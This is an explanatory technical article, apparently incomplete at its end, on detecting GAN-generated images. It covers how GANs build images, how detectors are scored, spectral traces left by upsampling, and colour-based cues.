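# Detecting GAN-Generated Images with Gradients and Gram Matrices

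## GANs, image detectors and how detectors are scored

Detecting GAN-generated images is a branch of image forensics, the study of where a picture came from and whether someone has altered it. A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two neural networks that train against each other until one of them can turn random numbers into a convincing photograph of a person or place that never existed. People often cannot tell the best of these pictures from real ones, but the pictures carry small statistical regularities that camera photographs lack. Researchers have built many programs, called detectors, to find these regularities. Some detectors use gradients, which measure how fast a value changes, and others use correlations between the visual patterns that a neural network responds to.

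### How a GAN makes an image

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced the design. One network, the generator, takes a random vector (a list of random numbers) and returns an image. The other, the discriminator, takes an image and returns the probability that it came from a collection of real photographs and not from the generator. Training alternates between the two. The discriminator's weights, the adjustable numbers inside it, shift so that it separates real from generated images better; then the generator's weights shift so that the discriminator rates its images as more likely to be real. Goodfellow and colleagues wrote the whole contest as one expression:

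$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_x[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_z[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

Here x is a real image, z is a random vector, G(z) is the image the generator makes from z, D is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that an image is real, and E denotes an average. Training the discriminator increases the expression, and training the generator decreases it. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that, for networks of unlimited capacity, this competition has a single equilibrium, where generated images follow the same distribution as real ones and the discriminator returns one half for every image. In practice, GANs do not reach this equilibrium, so a detector can look for the remaining differences between generated and real images.

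The generator never receives a real photograph and learns only through the discriminator. Training computes how the discriminator's output would change if each pixel of a generated image changed slightly, then uses this to update the generator's weights.

The first GANs used layers in which every unit connects to every value in the previous layer. *Image Generation Models* (Shirvani, 2026) traces the architecture of later GANs to DCGAN, a 2015 design that replaced most of these layers with convolutions. A convolution slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across an image. The filter is often three by three. At each position, the convolution multiplies each value under the filter by the corresponding weight and adds up the products. The resulting grid of sums is a feature map, whose values are large where the image matches the filter's pattern, such as a vertical edge. A convolution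 layer applies many filters, and the next layer's filters run over the whole stack of feature maps.

ProGAN, the GAN on which most detectors train, shows how the pieces fit together. Karras, Aila and colleagues (2017), in *Progressive Growing of GANs for Improved Quality, Stability, and Variation*, list its generator layer by layer:

1. The input is a vector of 512 random numbers.
2. A first convolution block turns it into 512 feature maps, each only four values wide and four high.
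3. An upsampling layer doubles the width and height by copying each value into a two-by-two block.
4. Two convolution layers then rework the enlarged maps.
5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until, after eight doublings, the maps measure 1,024 by 1,024. Their number has meanwhile fallen from 512 to 16.
6. A last convolution mixes the 16 maps into three: the red, green and blue values of the picture.

Copying adds no information, so the convolutions have to supply all the detail as sixteen grid positions grow to more than a million pixels. DCGAN instead uses a transposed convolution, which enlarges and filters its maps in one step with learned weights, but it also has to build a large grid from a small one. ProGAN's discriminator is roughly the generator in reverse, shrinking a picture step by step to a single number. Developers normally discard the discriminator after training.

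### Fake faces, and the move to diffusion models

The best-known misuse of GANs is the fake profile picture. In February 2019 the website This Person Does Not Exist opened, showing a new face made by StyleGAN, a GAN, each time a visitor reloaded the page. Late that year Facebook took down a network of more than 900 accounts, pages and groups, some with AI-generated profile pictures, that had spent over 9 million dollars on advertisements promoting Donald Trump. Nimmo and Agranovich (2022) reported in Meta's *Recapping Our 2022 Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior Enforcements* that by 2022 more than two-thirds of the covert influence networks the company disrupted had accounts with profile pictures probably made by a GAN. A reverse-image search can expose a stolen stock photo but not a newly generated face. Generated faces gave the operators little protection from Meta, though, because its investigators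 look at how accounts behave.

Such accounts are a tiny share of those on Twitter. Ricker, Assenmacher and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Generated Faces in the Real World*, ran a detector over nearly 15 million Twitter profile pictures from March 2023 and found 7,723 generated faces, or 0.052%. Their detector targeted the output of that one website, so it may have missed faces from other generators. Yang, Singh and Menczer (2024), in *Characteristics and prevalence of fake social media profiles with AI-generated faces*, estimated a lower bound of 0.021% to 0.044%, or around 10,000 accounts active each day. The accounts they examined spread scams and spam and amplified coordinated messages.

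GANs are no longer the leading image generators. Diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it over many steps, soon surpassed them in quality and variety, according to the review *Vision-centric generative AI models* (2026). GANs are still faster, since they need only one pass through the network, while a diffusion model may need tens or hundreds. Other current systems are autoregressive, meaning that they build an image piece by piece, with each piece conditioned on those before it. *REALIS* (2026), a benchmark of 42 text-to-image generators, contains no older GANs. In preliminary trials, those GANs could not follow detailed prompts, and most of the study's detectors separated GAN images from real ones almost perfectly.

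### Training on one generator

A detector is usually a classifier, a network that labels its input, here as "real" or "fake". It learns from a collection of labelled examples called its training set. The standard choice, and the baseline for most later methods, is ResNet, a convolutional network in which each block of layers adds its input to its output, which makes very deep networks trainable. The usual version, ResNet-50, has 50 layers. Developers generally start from a copy already trained to recognise objects in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They replace its last layer with one that returns a single score between 0 and 1, and call an image fake when the score passes 0.5.

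A classifier of this kind easily learns to recognise images from a given GAN, but early studies found that it then did little better than guessing on images from another. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *CNN-generated images are surprisingly easy to spot... for now*, asked whether one detector could work on images from all GANs ("CNN" is short for convolutional neural network). The only fakes they trained it on came from ProGAN, using 20 copies of the model, each trained on a different category of object. The training set had 18,000 fakes and 18,000 real photographs per category, or 720,000 images in total. During training they randomly blurred some images and recompressed others as JPEG files, which discourages a classifier from relying on the most fragile detail.

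For testing, they built ForenSynths, a collection of images from 11 generators. Six are GANs: ProGAN, StyleGAN, BigGAN, CycleGAN, StarGAN and GauGAN. The other five are DeepFakes, which swaps faces, two systems that draw a scene from a layout, one that sharpens low-resolution pictures, and one that brightens photographs taken in the dark. Each generator's images come with matching real ones. The detector was trained only on ProGAN, and it transferred to most of the unseen generators, meaning those whose images were not in the training set. But its accuracy, the share of all test images it labeled correctly, was only 70.2% on BigGAN, 53.5% on DeepFakes and 50.5% on the sharpening system.

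Training detectors only on ProGAN images became a convention, partly because it keeps results comparable across papers, and the practice has outlasted ProGAN's relevance. One version of the detector in *PGC* (2026) still trains on a reduced ProGAN training set, with 144,000 images from four of the 20 categories (cars, cats, chairs and horses). A second version trains on images from a diffusion model.

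A detector can lose much of its accuracy on images from GANs it wasn't trained on. *Are GAN generated images easy to detect?* (Gragnaniello, Cozzolino and colleagues, 2021) tested the ResNet of Wang and colleagues, which was trained on fakes from ProGAN alone. Its accuracy was 99.3% on ProGAN images, 84.3% on StarGAN, 75.9% on StyleGAN and 59.2% on BigGAN. ResNet shrinks an image in its first layers, which throws away fine detail. When Gragnaniello and colleagues removed that early shrinking and trained with a wider range of random distortions, still using only ProGAN fakes, accuracy rose above 90% on every GAN in the test.

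Detecting images from a different kind of generator is harder. *GenSyn10* (2026) summarises earlier findings that detectors trained on GANs fail on diffusion images, and vice versa. Pilavcı, Mallet and colleagues still start from the observation that detectors are usually not robust to generators outside the training set (*Out-of-distribution AI-generated image detection with zero-phase deconvolution for residual whitening*, 2026).

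### What the scores mean

Real accuracy is the share of real images that a detector labels real, and fake accuracy is the share of generated images that it labels fake. On a balanced test, with as many real images as fakes, overall accuracy is the average of the two. An overall accuracy near 50% often comes from high accuracy on one class and low accuracy on the other, rather than from guessing.

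Suppose a test has 1,000 real images and 1,000 fakes. A detector that calls every image real has an accuracy of 100% on the real images, 0% on the fakes and 50% overall. Tossing a coin for each image would also give about 50% overall, but about 50% on both the real images and the fakes, so overall accuracy alone isn't enough to distinguish the two detectors.

Ojha, Li and Lee (2023), in *Towards Universal Fake Image Detectors that Generalize Across Generative Models*, split the scores of the ProGAN-trained ResNet in this way:

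| Generator | Type | Real accuracy (%) | Fake accuracy (%) | Overall accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CycleGAN | GAN | 98.64 | 62.91 | 80.77 |
| GauGAN | GAN | 99.40 | 59.10 | 79.25 |
| Latent diffusion | Diffusion | 99.61 | 3.05 | 51.33 |
| Guided diffusion | Diffusion | 99.14 | 4.67 | 51.90 |
| DALL-E | Autoregressive | 99.61 | 4.90 | 52.26 |

The detector hardly ever labels a real photograph as fake, but it misses about 97% of latent diffusion images. Even on the two GANs, it misses around 40% of fakes, which is not clear from the overall figure of 80%.

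Average precision measures whether fakes tend to get higher scores than real images, regardless of the cut-off. To compute it, we sort the test images from highest to lowest score, find the share of fakes among the images down to and including each fake, and average those shares. If two fakes score 0.40 and 0.30 and two real images score 0.20 and 0.10, both fakes rank first and average precision is 100%. With a cut-off of 0.5, however, the detector calls all four images real, so its accuracy is 50%. If one of the real images had scored 0.35 instead, the shares at the two fakes would be 1/1 and 2/3, and average precision would drop to 83%.

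A high average precision therefore shows that a good cut-off exists, but not where it is, and a user facing an unseen generator has no labelled examples to find it with. Gragnaniello and colleagues met this problem with a related ranking score, the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen fake scores higher than a randomly chosen real image. Several detectors had an AUC above 0.9, but accuracy at the fixed cut-off of 0.5 was much less encouraging. With false alarms allowed on 5% of real images, the ProGAN-trained ResNet caught only 45.2% of BigGAN's fakes.

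Another limit of balanced tests is that real collections are far from balanced. A program that called every profile picture real would be 99.948% accurate at the rate of fakes that Ricker and colleagues found on Twitter. At that rate, a detector with 99% real accuracy would wrongly flag about 10,000 genuine pictures in every million and catch at most 520 fakes. Screening at that scale therefore requires extremely high real accuracy for the flags to be useful. Ricker and colleagues estimated that only 1.4% of the pictures their detector flagged were genuine, but they had trained it to detect one kind of face, using images that Twitter had already processed.

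### Why the ordinary classifier fails

Ojha and colleagues think the figures in their table are lopsided because the ResNet learns the traces of GAN images and little about what makes a photograph real, since spotting the traces is enough to do well in training. "Real" then becomes what they call a sink class, a label for everything that lacks GAN traces, including diffusion images. Their evidence is a plot of the network's internal features, in which ProGAN fakes form a tight cluster, while real photographs and diffusion images fall together in a looser one. Even with the cut-off that worked best on the test images, which a real user could not know, the ResNet did worse than their own approach, which reads features from a network never trained to detect fakes.

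Other researchers kept a ResNet-style classifier but changed the information it uses. Gram-Net adds measurements of how strongly pairs of feature maps respond together. LGrad replaces the image with its gradient under a second, fixed network. This is an input gradient, the change in the network's output per small change in each input pixel. An image gradient is instead the difference in value between neighbouring pixels, and computing it requires no network.

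## The traces that upsampling leaves in an image

Each time a generator doubles the width and height of its feature maps, it must fill three new positions for every existing value. The rule that fills them correlates neighbouring pixels in a regular pattern, which later convolutions weaken but don't fully remove. Most early detectors that used these traces looked for them in the image's frequency spectrum.

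### Three ways to enlarge a grid

Take a row of two values, [3, 7], that a generator has to turn into four.

Nearest-neighbour upsampling, which ProGAN uses, copies each value, so [3, 7] becomes [3, 3, 7, 7]. Bilinear upsampling places the average of two neighbours between them, which gives [3, 5, 7, 7] (the last value is repeated because it has no right-hand neighbour). Transposed convolution inserts zeros to get [3, 0, 7, 0], then runs a filter with learned weights along the row to fill each gap from the values around it.

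Zhang, Karaman and Chang (2019) point out in *Detecting and Simulating Artifacts in GAN Fake Images* that nearest-neighbour upsampling is also zero insertion followed by a filter, but with fixed weights. For example, inserting zeros into [3, 7] gives [3, 0, 7, 0], and adding each value to the one on its left gives [3, 3, 7, 7]. Bilinear upsampling works the same way, with the filter [½, 1, ½], so the three operations differ only in the filter.

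The convolutions that come next blur the copied pairs. Suppose the next filter is [1, 2, 1] divided by 4, which replaces each value with a weighted average of itself and its two neighbours. If we repeat the end values at the edges, [3, 3, 7, 7] becomes [3, 4, 6, 7]. The values within each pair now differ by 1, which is still smaller than the step of 2 between the pairs.

A more general relation also holds after smoothing. Let a, b and c be three neighbouring values before upsampling. Copying and smoothing turn b into the pair (a + 3b)/4 and (3b + c)/4. The step inside this pair is (c − a)/4. The steps on either side of it are (b − a)/2 and (c − b)/2, and their average is also (c − a)/4. So the step inside every pair equals the mean of the two steps around it, whatever the picture shows. A photograph would not be expected to follow this rule at every second pixel unless someone had enlarged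 it in the same way.

In a real generator the relation is never this exact, because the filter weights are learned, many feature maps are mixed, and there are nonlinear functions between the layers. But a convolution uses the same weights at every position, so the effect of the copying still repeats every two pixels. *Rethinking the Up-Sampling Operations in CNN-based Generative Network for Generalizable Deepfake Detection* (Tan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) bases its detector, NPR, on this dependence between neighbouring pixels.

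### Checkerboards

Transposed convolution can leave a visible checkerboard pattern in an image. For example, inserting zeros into a row of ones gives [1, 0, 1, 0, 1], and applying the filter [1, 1, 1] to that row gives [1, 2, 1, 2, 1], because the filter covers one original value at some positions and two at others. In two dimensions the unevenness multiplies, so some pixels receive four times as many inputs as others.

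Odena, Dumoulin and Olah (2016), in *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts*, explained that this uneven overlap arises when the filter's width is not divisible by the spacing between the original values. A filter of width four avoids it when the grid doubles. But they found that networks with even overlap often learn weights that produce similar, milder patterns.

Their best evidence about the cause comes from generators with random weights. A generator with transposed convolutions produced checkerboards before any training, so adversarial training could not have caused them. Transposed convolutions in the last two layers produced patterns that repeat every two and every four pixels, while using one only in the last layer left just the two-pixel pattern. Using nearest-neighbour resizing followed by an ordinary convolution in every upsampling layer removed the visible patterns entirely.

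The discriminator can also contribute to checkerboard patterns. Computing the gradient of a convolution layer involves a transposed convolution, so the gradients that guide the generator can contain checkerboards. Odena and colleagues saw strong two-pixel patterns when the discriminator's first layer skipped every other position, and very mild ones when it did not.

### Why inserted zeros copy the spectrum

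Many generated images show no visible checkerboard, but the trace can still appear in their spectrum. The discrete Fourier transform rewrites a row of N values as a sum of waves:

$$X(k) = \sum_{n=0}^{N-1} x(n)\, e^{-2\pi i k n/N}$$

Here x(n) is the value at position n, and X(k) gives the strength and offset of the wave that repeats k times along the row. Small values of k describe slow changes, such as a gradual shift in brightness across a sky. The fastest wave, at k = N/2, alternates at every step. Above k = N/2, the same waves appear again in mirror order.

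Zhang and colleagues worked out what happens when zeros go between the values. The new row x′ has 2N entries, and since the zeros add nothing to the sum, only the original values count:

$$X'(k) = \sum_{n=0}^{N-1} x(n)\, e^{-2\pi i k (2n)/(2N)} = X(k)$$

The same sum for the upper half of the new spectrum gives

$$X'(k+N) = \sum_{n=0}^{N-1} x(n)\, e^{-2\pi i k n/N}\, e^{-2\pi i n} = X(k)$$

because the last factor equals 1 for every whole number n. The new spectrum therefore contains the old one twice. In the example, [3, 7] has the transform [10, −4], and [3, 0, 7, 0] has [10, −4, 10, −4]. The second 10 belongs to the fastest wave in the new row, the alternation between values and zeros.

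The filter that follows should remove the copies and keep the originals. It multiplies each wave by a factor that depends on the wave's frequency, and for small filters this factor falls off gradually as frequency rises. For example, when a row of 128 values is doubled to 256, a wave that repeats 32 times along the row remains, and zero insertion adds a copy that repeats 96 times. The nearest-neighbour filter leaves the copy with 41% of the original wave's strength, and then applying the [1, 2, 1] smoothing from the earlier example cuts that to 7%. Only the copy of the row's average brightness disappears completely.

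A stronger filter would remove more of the copy but also fine detail, and the blur would make the image easy to recognise as fake. A transposed convolution learns its filter weights, so the filter may not suppress high frequencies at all. Durall, Keuper and Keuper (2020), in *Watch your Up-Convolution*, add that the usual three-by-three filters are too small to correct such a wide band of frequencies. They tested this on a small network that shrinks photographs and enlarges them again, adding a penalty for errors in the spectrum. Neither one nor three layers of three-by-three filters could remove the distortion, but three layers of five-by-five filters greatly reduced it.

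### Early detectors that read the spectrum

Zhang and colleagues trained a 34-layer ResNet on the logarithm of each image's spectrum. Their fakes came from CycleGAN, which translates one kind of picture into another, such as horses into zebras. They tested on 14 categories. A classifier trained only on real and fake horse images averaged 81.2% accuracy using pixels and 92.9% using spectra.

They also built AutoGAN, which makes it possible to train a detector without fakes from the GAN it is meant to detect. AutoGAN has CycleGAN's architecture but learns to reproduce the photograph it receives, so its output looks like the original but carries upsampling traces. A spectrum classifier trained on 4,000 varied photographs and their AutoGAN copies reached 92.3% on the CycleGAN test without training on any CycleGAN images. The result depended heavily on the choice of training photographs. The average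 was 94.0% when the classifier trained only on horses and 52.2% when it trained only on oranges.

These detectors worked when the unseen generator upsampled its feature maps in the same way as the generator behind the training fakes. The horse-trained spectrum classifier scored 100% on StarGAN, whose generator resembles CycleGAN's, but 50.3% on GauGAN, which uses five nearest-neighbour steps. Zhang and colleagues then retrained CycleGAN with different upsampling layers. A classifier trained on fakes made with transposed convolutions scored 54.0% on nearest-neighbour fakes, and training on both kinds raised this to 96.5%. JPEG compression lowered scores by a similar amount, from 92.9% to 48.1% for the horse-trained classifier. Retraining on compressed images raised its score to 89.3%, but Zhang and colleagues had compressed only the fakes, so the classifier may partly have learned to recognise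 compression.

Frank, Eisenhofer and colleagues (2020), in *Leveraging Frequency Analysis for Deep Fake Image Recognition*, used the discrete cosine transform, a relative of the Fourier transform that JPEG also uses. Averaged over 10,000 images per generator, the spectra of BigGAN, ProGAN, StyleGAN and an improved DCGAN often showed a grid-like pattern that real photographs lacked. ProGAN, BigGAN and StyleGAN had all moved away from transposed convolution and no longer produced visible checkerboards, but their spectra still showed traces of upsampling.

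These traces can be plain enough for a linear classifier, which only adds up weighted inputs, to detect. In a test on StyleGAN faces and the real faces StyleGAN was trained on, such a classifier reached 75.78% accuracy from pixels and 100% from frequencies. Frank and colleagues then trained three versions of StyleGAN on bedroom photographs, changing only the upsampling. The standard "bilinear" version uses the copying and [1, 2, 1] smoothing from the worked example. The "binomial" version smooths with a wider filter, [1, 4, 6, 4, 1].

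| Upsampling in StyleGAN | Linear classifier on pixels (%) | Linear classifier on frequencies (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour | 74.77 | 98.24 |
| Bilinear | 62.13 | 85.96 |
| Binomial | 52.64 | 84.20 |

More smoothing made the fakes harder to spot, as expected if upsampling causes the traces. A small convolutional network still separated all three versions from real images perfectly. Each classifier was trained and tested on images from the same generator, so the scores show that the traces exist but are weak evidence of how well the classifiers would work on unseen generators.

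Frank and colleagues also trained a small network to tell which of four GANs had made an image, or whether it was real. It scored 99.64% on clean bedroom images. When they altered about half of the test images, accuracy fell to 61.42% with blur, 71.86% with JPEG compression and 48.99% with added noise. Training on similarly altered images raised it to between 89% and 95%.

Durall and colleagues reduced each spectrum to a single curve by summing the energy at each frequency over all directions. A simple classifier on this curve labelled every test image correctly on two collections of faces, one of them with only 16 labelled training images. On small face crops from manipulated videos, it labelled only 85% of single frames correctly. Transposed convolutions added too much high-frequency energy, while interpolation followed by convolution left too little. A detector that learns from the first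 kind of generator to treat excess high-frequency energy as a sign of a fake will therefore be wrong about the second.

### Do the traces carry over to other GANs?

Jeong, Kim and colleagues (2022) found in *FrePGAN* that the average spectrum of fakes is easy to tell from that of real images, but that its pattern varies with both the GAN and the kind of object in the picture. A detector can therefore do very well in training by memorising one pattern that is of little use for other GANs or objects.

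The remedy in FrePGAN is a second GAN that adds a faint disturbance to every image, real or fake, until the spectra look alike. The classifier trains alongside this GAN, so it can use the frequency pattern early on but has to find other cues as the pattern fades. With training fakes from four ProGAN categories, FrePGAN averaged 79.4% over eight generators, compared with 78.9% for the frequency detector of Frank and colleagues, 67.7% for that of Durall and colleagues, and 67.1% for the pixel-based ResNet of Wang and colleagues.

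Those scores support the objection less clearly than one might expect. FrePGAN, which hides the frequency pattern, was only half a point more accurate overall than the better frequency detector, and it was much less accurate on BigGAN, at 69.2% against 88.7%. Its overall lead in average precision was larger, at 87.2% against 76.5%, so it ranked images better than its accuracy suggests. Both frequency detectors were at least as accurate on average as the classifier that worked on plain pixels.

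The frequency detectors did much worse in another retest. In *Detecting Generated Images by Real Images*, Liu, Yang and colleagues trained detectors on all 20 ProGAN categories and tested them on 11 sets of fakes. Zhang and colleagues' spectrum classifier averaged 71.2% and Frank and colleagues' network 54.0%, against 81.4% for the pixel-based ResNet. Frank and colleagues' network scored only 57.4% even on ProGAN, where Jeong and colleagues measured 90.3%, so its low average looks more like a problem with training or set-up than a failure to generalise. Liu and colleagues also found that the spectral peaks in the images' noise had a period of 4 for GANs with nearest-neighbour upsampling and 8 for StyleGAN and StyleGAN2, which use bilinear upsampling. This difference is one reason why patterns might not transfer between generators.

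A generator might not need to leave a spectral trace at all. Dzanic, Shah and Witherden (2019), in *Fourier Spectrum Discrepancies in Deep Network Generated Images*, observed that the energy of real photographs keeps falling towards the highest frequencies while that of generated images stays roughly constant, and they built a detector on this difference. Chandrasegaran, Tran and Cheung (2021), in *A Closer Look at Fourier Spectrum Discrepancies for CNN-generated Images Detection*, asked whether this difference was a lasting property of convolutional generators or resulted from one design choice.

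They changed only the last upsampling step. A grid's spacing limits the frequencies it can hold, so they reasoned that the smaller, earlier grids were unlikely to be directly responsible for errors at the highest frequencies. In three GANs that use transposed convolutions, they replaced the final transposed convolution with different combinations of scaling method, filter size and number of layers. Every version with zero insertion kept the excess energy. Of the 24 versions with nearest-neighbour or bilinear scaling, 22 avoided it, and image quality stayed comparable.

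Chandrasegaran and colleagues then trained Dzanic and colleagues' detector on fakes from each unmodified GAN. It caught between 68% and nearly 100% of the fakes from versions that used zero insertion, but fewer than 1% from versions that used the other scaling methods. Chandrasegaran's group also noticed that the published code for Durall and colleagues' spectral penalty used nearest-neighbour scaling and three five-by-five layers at the end. In their own tests, this architecture generally matched the real spectrum without the penalty.

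This disproves the claim that convolutional generators always get the high-frequency fall-off wrong, but it doesn't show that they can avoid every spectral trace. Chandrasegaran and colleagues compared curves averaged over all directions, which can hide isolated peaks such as the grid that Frank and colleagues saw. Chandrasegaran's group also presents its GANs as counterexamples, without claiming that the change works everywhere. When they tried it on StarGAN, bilinear scaling matched the real spectrum but nearest-neighbour scaling did not.

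### Diffusion decoders and current generators

Like GANs, many diffusion models use upsampling. They work on a small grid of numbers, called a latent, and a separate network, the decoder, enlarges it into the finished picture. The decoder is half of a variational autoencoder (VAE), a pair of networks that learns to compress images and restore them.

That design makes it possible to test where the trace comes from by sending a photograph through the VAE without any diffusion. *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (2026) did this with the VAE of Stable Diffusion 1.4. Encoding and decoding the photograph reproduced 97.3% of the spectral shift that appears when the whole system repaints part of a picture, and the diffusion network added only 1.6%. Because the decoder redraws every pixel, even the parts of the photograph that the user left alone acquire the trace.

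*Understanding Why Foundation Models Work for Diffusion-Generated Image Detection* (2026) also attributes the high-frequency traces in diffusion images to this final decoding and likens them to the spectral peaks of GANs. It finds further traces at medium and low frequencies, and shows that detectors built on large pretrained networks rely on these lower-frequency traces. *Order within Chaos* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that diffusion images tend to have too little fine variation. Under its assumptions, a VAE smooths away part of a photograph's sensor noise, and the diffusion process leaves even less random detail.

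Other recent work questions whether upsampling is the main cause. In *Spectral Tail Auxiliary Learning for AI-Generated Image Detection*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that some generators produce too much high-frequency energy and others too little. But in images from GANs, diffusion models, autoregressive models and VAEs, they found that the energy curve turns upwards at the highest frequencies. They trace this upturn to the nonlinear functions between layers, which create new frequencies, while convolutions can only strengthen or weaken existing ones. Squaring a wave, for instance, gives a constant plus a wave of twice the frequency. Over many layers, these new frequencies can accumulate at the top of the spectrum.

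They replaced the nonlinear functions in Stable Diffusion's VAE with ones that pass values through unchanged, and the upturn almost disappeared. Replacing the trained weights with random ones also weakened it substantially. So the nonlinear functions seem necessary for the upturn, at least in that network. The upturn may not be universal, though. The GANs of Chandrasegaran and colleagues were also trained networks with nonlinear functions, and most of those with interpolation in the last step followed the curve for real images reasonably well.

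In *SlopeGuard*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how steeply energy falls with frequency in 1,000 real and 1,000 generated images for each of eight generators. Real and generated images differed systematically, but the size of the difference depended on the generator and the two groups often overlapped, so no single threshold worked for all eight generators. Their detector therefore uses the slope as one extra number alongside the features of a large pretrained network.

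## The traces that GANs leave in colour

Upsampling leaves traces in the relationships between neighbouring pixels. The generator produces colour in its last layer, which converts feature maps into red, green and blue values. A camera converts light into the same three values, but under physical limits that a generator lacks, and several detectors look for the resulting differences.

### How a camera and a GAN form colour

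Each position on a camera's sensor measures how much light reaches it, but not the light's colour. Manufacturers therefore cover the sensor with a mosaic of red, green and blue filters, so each position records one colour. The camera's software estimates the other two from neighbouring positions, a step called demosaicing. It then corrects for the colour of the lighting (white balance) and fits the result into the 0 to 255 range that ordinary image files use.

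A red filter passes some wavelengths better than others, so a red reading is a weighted sum of the light at all wavelengths. McCloskey and Albright (2018), in *Detecting GAN-generated Imagery using Color Cues*, compare this with the sum in a GAN's last layer. In ProGAN, the red value of the pixel at position (x, y) is a weighted sum of the values that 16 feature maps hold there:

$$R(x,y) = \sum_{j=1}^{16} w_j \, b_j(x,y)$$

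Here b_j is the value in feature map j and w_j is its weight for red. Green and blue have their own sets of 16 weights.

A camera's colour weights can't be negative, because its sensor counts photons. Its three colour filters also overlap only partly. A GAN learns its weights in training, without either limit. McCloskey and Albright plotted the weights of a ProGAN that makes faces and found that the same feature map had the largest weight for all three colours. In two Canon cameras, each colour's response peaked at a different wavelength.

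The second difference comes from normalisation, a rescaling step that GANs use to keep training stable. ProGAN divides each of the N values at a pixel by their typical size:

$$b_j = \frac{a_j}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{c} a_c^2 + \epsilon}}$$

The a values are the values before rescaling, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. For example, if there are only two feature maps, with values 3 and 4 at a pixel, the divisor is 3.54 and the results are 0.85 and 1.13. Values of 30 and 40 would give the same results. Rescaling therefore removes the overall strength of the response at a pixel and keeps only the proportions between the maps.

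The light reaching a camera has no fixed upper limit, and its strength varies so widely within a scene that a single exposure often leaves some pixels saturated (stuck at the top of the range) and others almost black. McCloskey and Albright expected GAN images to contain fewer of both. Normalisation in the generator makes this likely but does not guarantee it, because large enough weights could still push a pixel's value beyond 255.

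### Two detectors built on the last layer

To test the first idea, McCloskey and Albright measured the share of pixels in each image at or above brightness levels of 240, 245, 250 and 255. They trained a linear classifier on these four numbers from 1,387 ProGAN images and from ImageNet photographs.

The test images came from a 2018 media forensics challenge run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. In one set, each image was either wholly generated or not generated. The other set consisted mostly of camera images, some with a GAN face in place of a real one. The AUC (0.5 for guessing) was 0.70 on the first set and 0.61 on the second, where the camera pixels around the face dilute the count. Adding the share of nearly black pixels lowered the AUC on the first set to 0.67, although the classifier could in principle have learned to ignore the extra numbers.

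This signal is real but weak. It would also be easy to disturb, because raising the contrast of a fake creates saturated pixels and lowering the contrast of a photograph removes them.

The second detector looked for the effect of the similar weights. If red, green and blue draw on the same feature maps, the three channels should be more closely related in a fake than in a photograph. To leave brightness out, McCloskey and Albright computed two ratios at every pixel:

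$$r = \frac{R}{R+G+B}, \qquad g = \frac{G}{R+G+B}$$

The pixels (200, 100, 50) and (100, 50, 25) both have r = 0.57 and g = 0.29, although the second is half as bright. The researchers counted how often each combination of r and g occurred in an image and fed the resulting table to a neural network.

The AUC was 0.56 on the wholly generated images and 0.54 on the replaced faces, barely better than chance. The choice of network may partly explain these low scores. McCloskey and Albright had too few images to train one from scratch, so they adapted a network trained to detect faked focus blur, and some of the real test pictures appeared to have retouched, blurry edges. The result is therefore stronger evidence against this detector than against the cue.

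### Colour with the brightness removed

GANs learn to imitate photographs as red, green and blue values (RGB), but the same colours can be written in other ways. One is YCbCr, which JPEG files use. Its first number, Y, is brightness, a weighted average of red, green and blue in which green counts most. The other two, Cb and Cr, measure how far blue and red lie from that average and are together called chrominance. The RGB pixel (200, 100, 50) has a brightness of about 124, so its blue lies 74 below and its red 76 above. Adding 20 to all three values raises the brightness by 20 and does not change the chrominance. Another system, HSV, separates hue (which colour it is) and saturation (vividness, not over-exposure) from brightness.

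Li, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Identification of Deep Network Generated Images Using Disparities in Color Components*, found that generated images were easier to tell from real ones in chrominance than in RGB. The gap was clearest after a filter had removed most of the picture's content. They turned this into a detector as follows:

1. Split the image into seven components: red, green, blue, hue, saturation, Cb and Cr.
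2. In each component, take the difference between every pixel and its neighbour, once across and once down. This is an image gradient, and it keeps fine variation while discarding most of the scene.
3. For red, green and blue, note only whether each difference is positive, and combine the three answers into one number from 0 to 7. Red counts 1, green 2 and blue 4, so positive differences in red and blue alone give 5.
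4. For the other four components, limit the differences to the range from −2 to 2, which leaves five possible values.
5. For each of the five resulting grids, compute a co-occurrence matrix, a table that counts how often particular values appear at a fixed distance and direction from each other. Here it counts runs of three adjacent values.

Merging each run with its mirror image leaves 588 counts per image, with 288 for red, green and blue together and 75 for each of the other four channels. A set of simple linear classifiers then separates real images from fake ones.

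Li, Li and colleagues tested the colour features on faces from three GANs (DCGAN, WGAN-GP and ProGAN) and a variational autoencoder. When the training and test images came from the same source, accuracy was at least 99.89% in all seven tests. Ten people who looked at the ProGAN faces and the corresponding real ones were right about 80% of the time. But a much larger set of 19,968 measurements, designed to detect photographs or masks used to fool face-recognition systems, did just as well as the colour features, so the matched tests were too easy to show which features were better.

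For a harder test, they trained the same GAN design separately on two collections of real faces, CelebA and LFW. They then trained a detector on one collection with its fakes and tested it on the other:

| GAN | Detector trained on | Detector tested on | Colour features (%) | Face-spoofing features (%) | GAN's own discriminator (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCGAN | CelebA | LFW | 100.00 | 100.00 | 78.62 |
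| DCGAN | LFW | CelebA | 99.73 | 99.69 | 64.76 |
| WGAN-GP | CelebA | LFW | 99.92 | 99.97 | 59.86 |
| WGAN-GP | LFW | CelebA | 98.28 | 92.18 | 51.44 |

The colour features were clearly better in only one of the four cases. In that case, they labelled 3.39% of real faces as fake, while the face-spoofing features labelled 15.64% as fake. The GANs' own discriminators, which are trained to tell real images from generated ones, did far worse than either set of features, so they make poor detectors.

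Even this harder test used the same GAN design for training and testing. Li, Li and colleagues also trained a classifier on real faces only and had it flag anything unusual, to imitate an investigator who knows nothing about the generator. With the classifier set to reject about 5% of real images, it caught 96.46% of WGAN-GP fakes at 128 by 128 pixels but only 32.04% at 64 by 64. It caught every DCGAN fake at both sizes. The features can therefore separate some GANs' fakes from real faces very well without any fakes to train on, but the detection rate depends on the generator and the image size.

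The features also measure how colour changes from one pixel to the next, which mixes colour with texture. The scores don't separate the contributions of the two.

### Whether a detector needs colour

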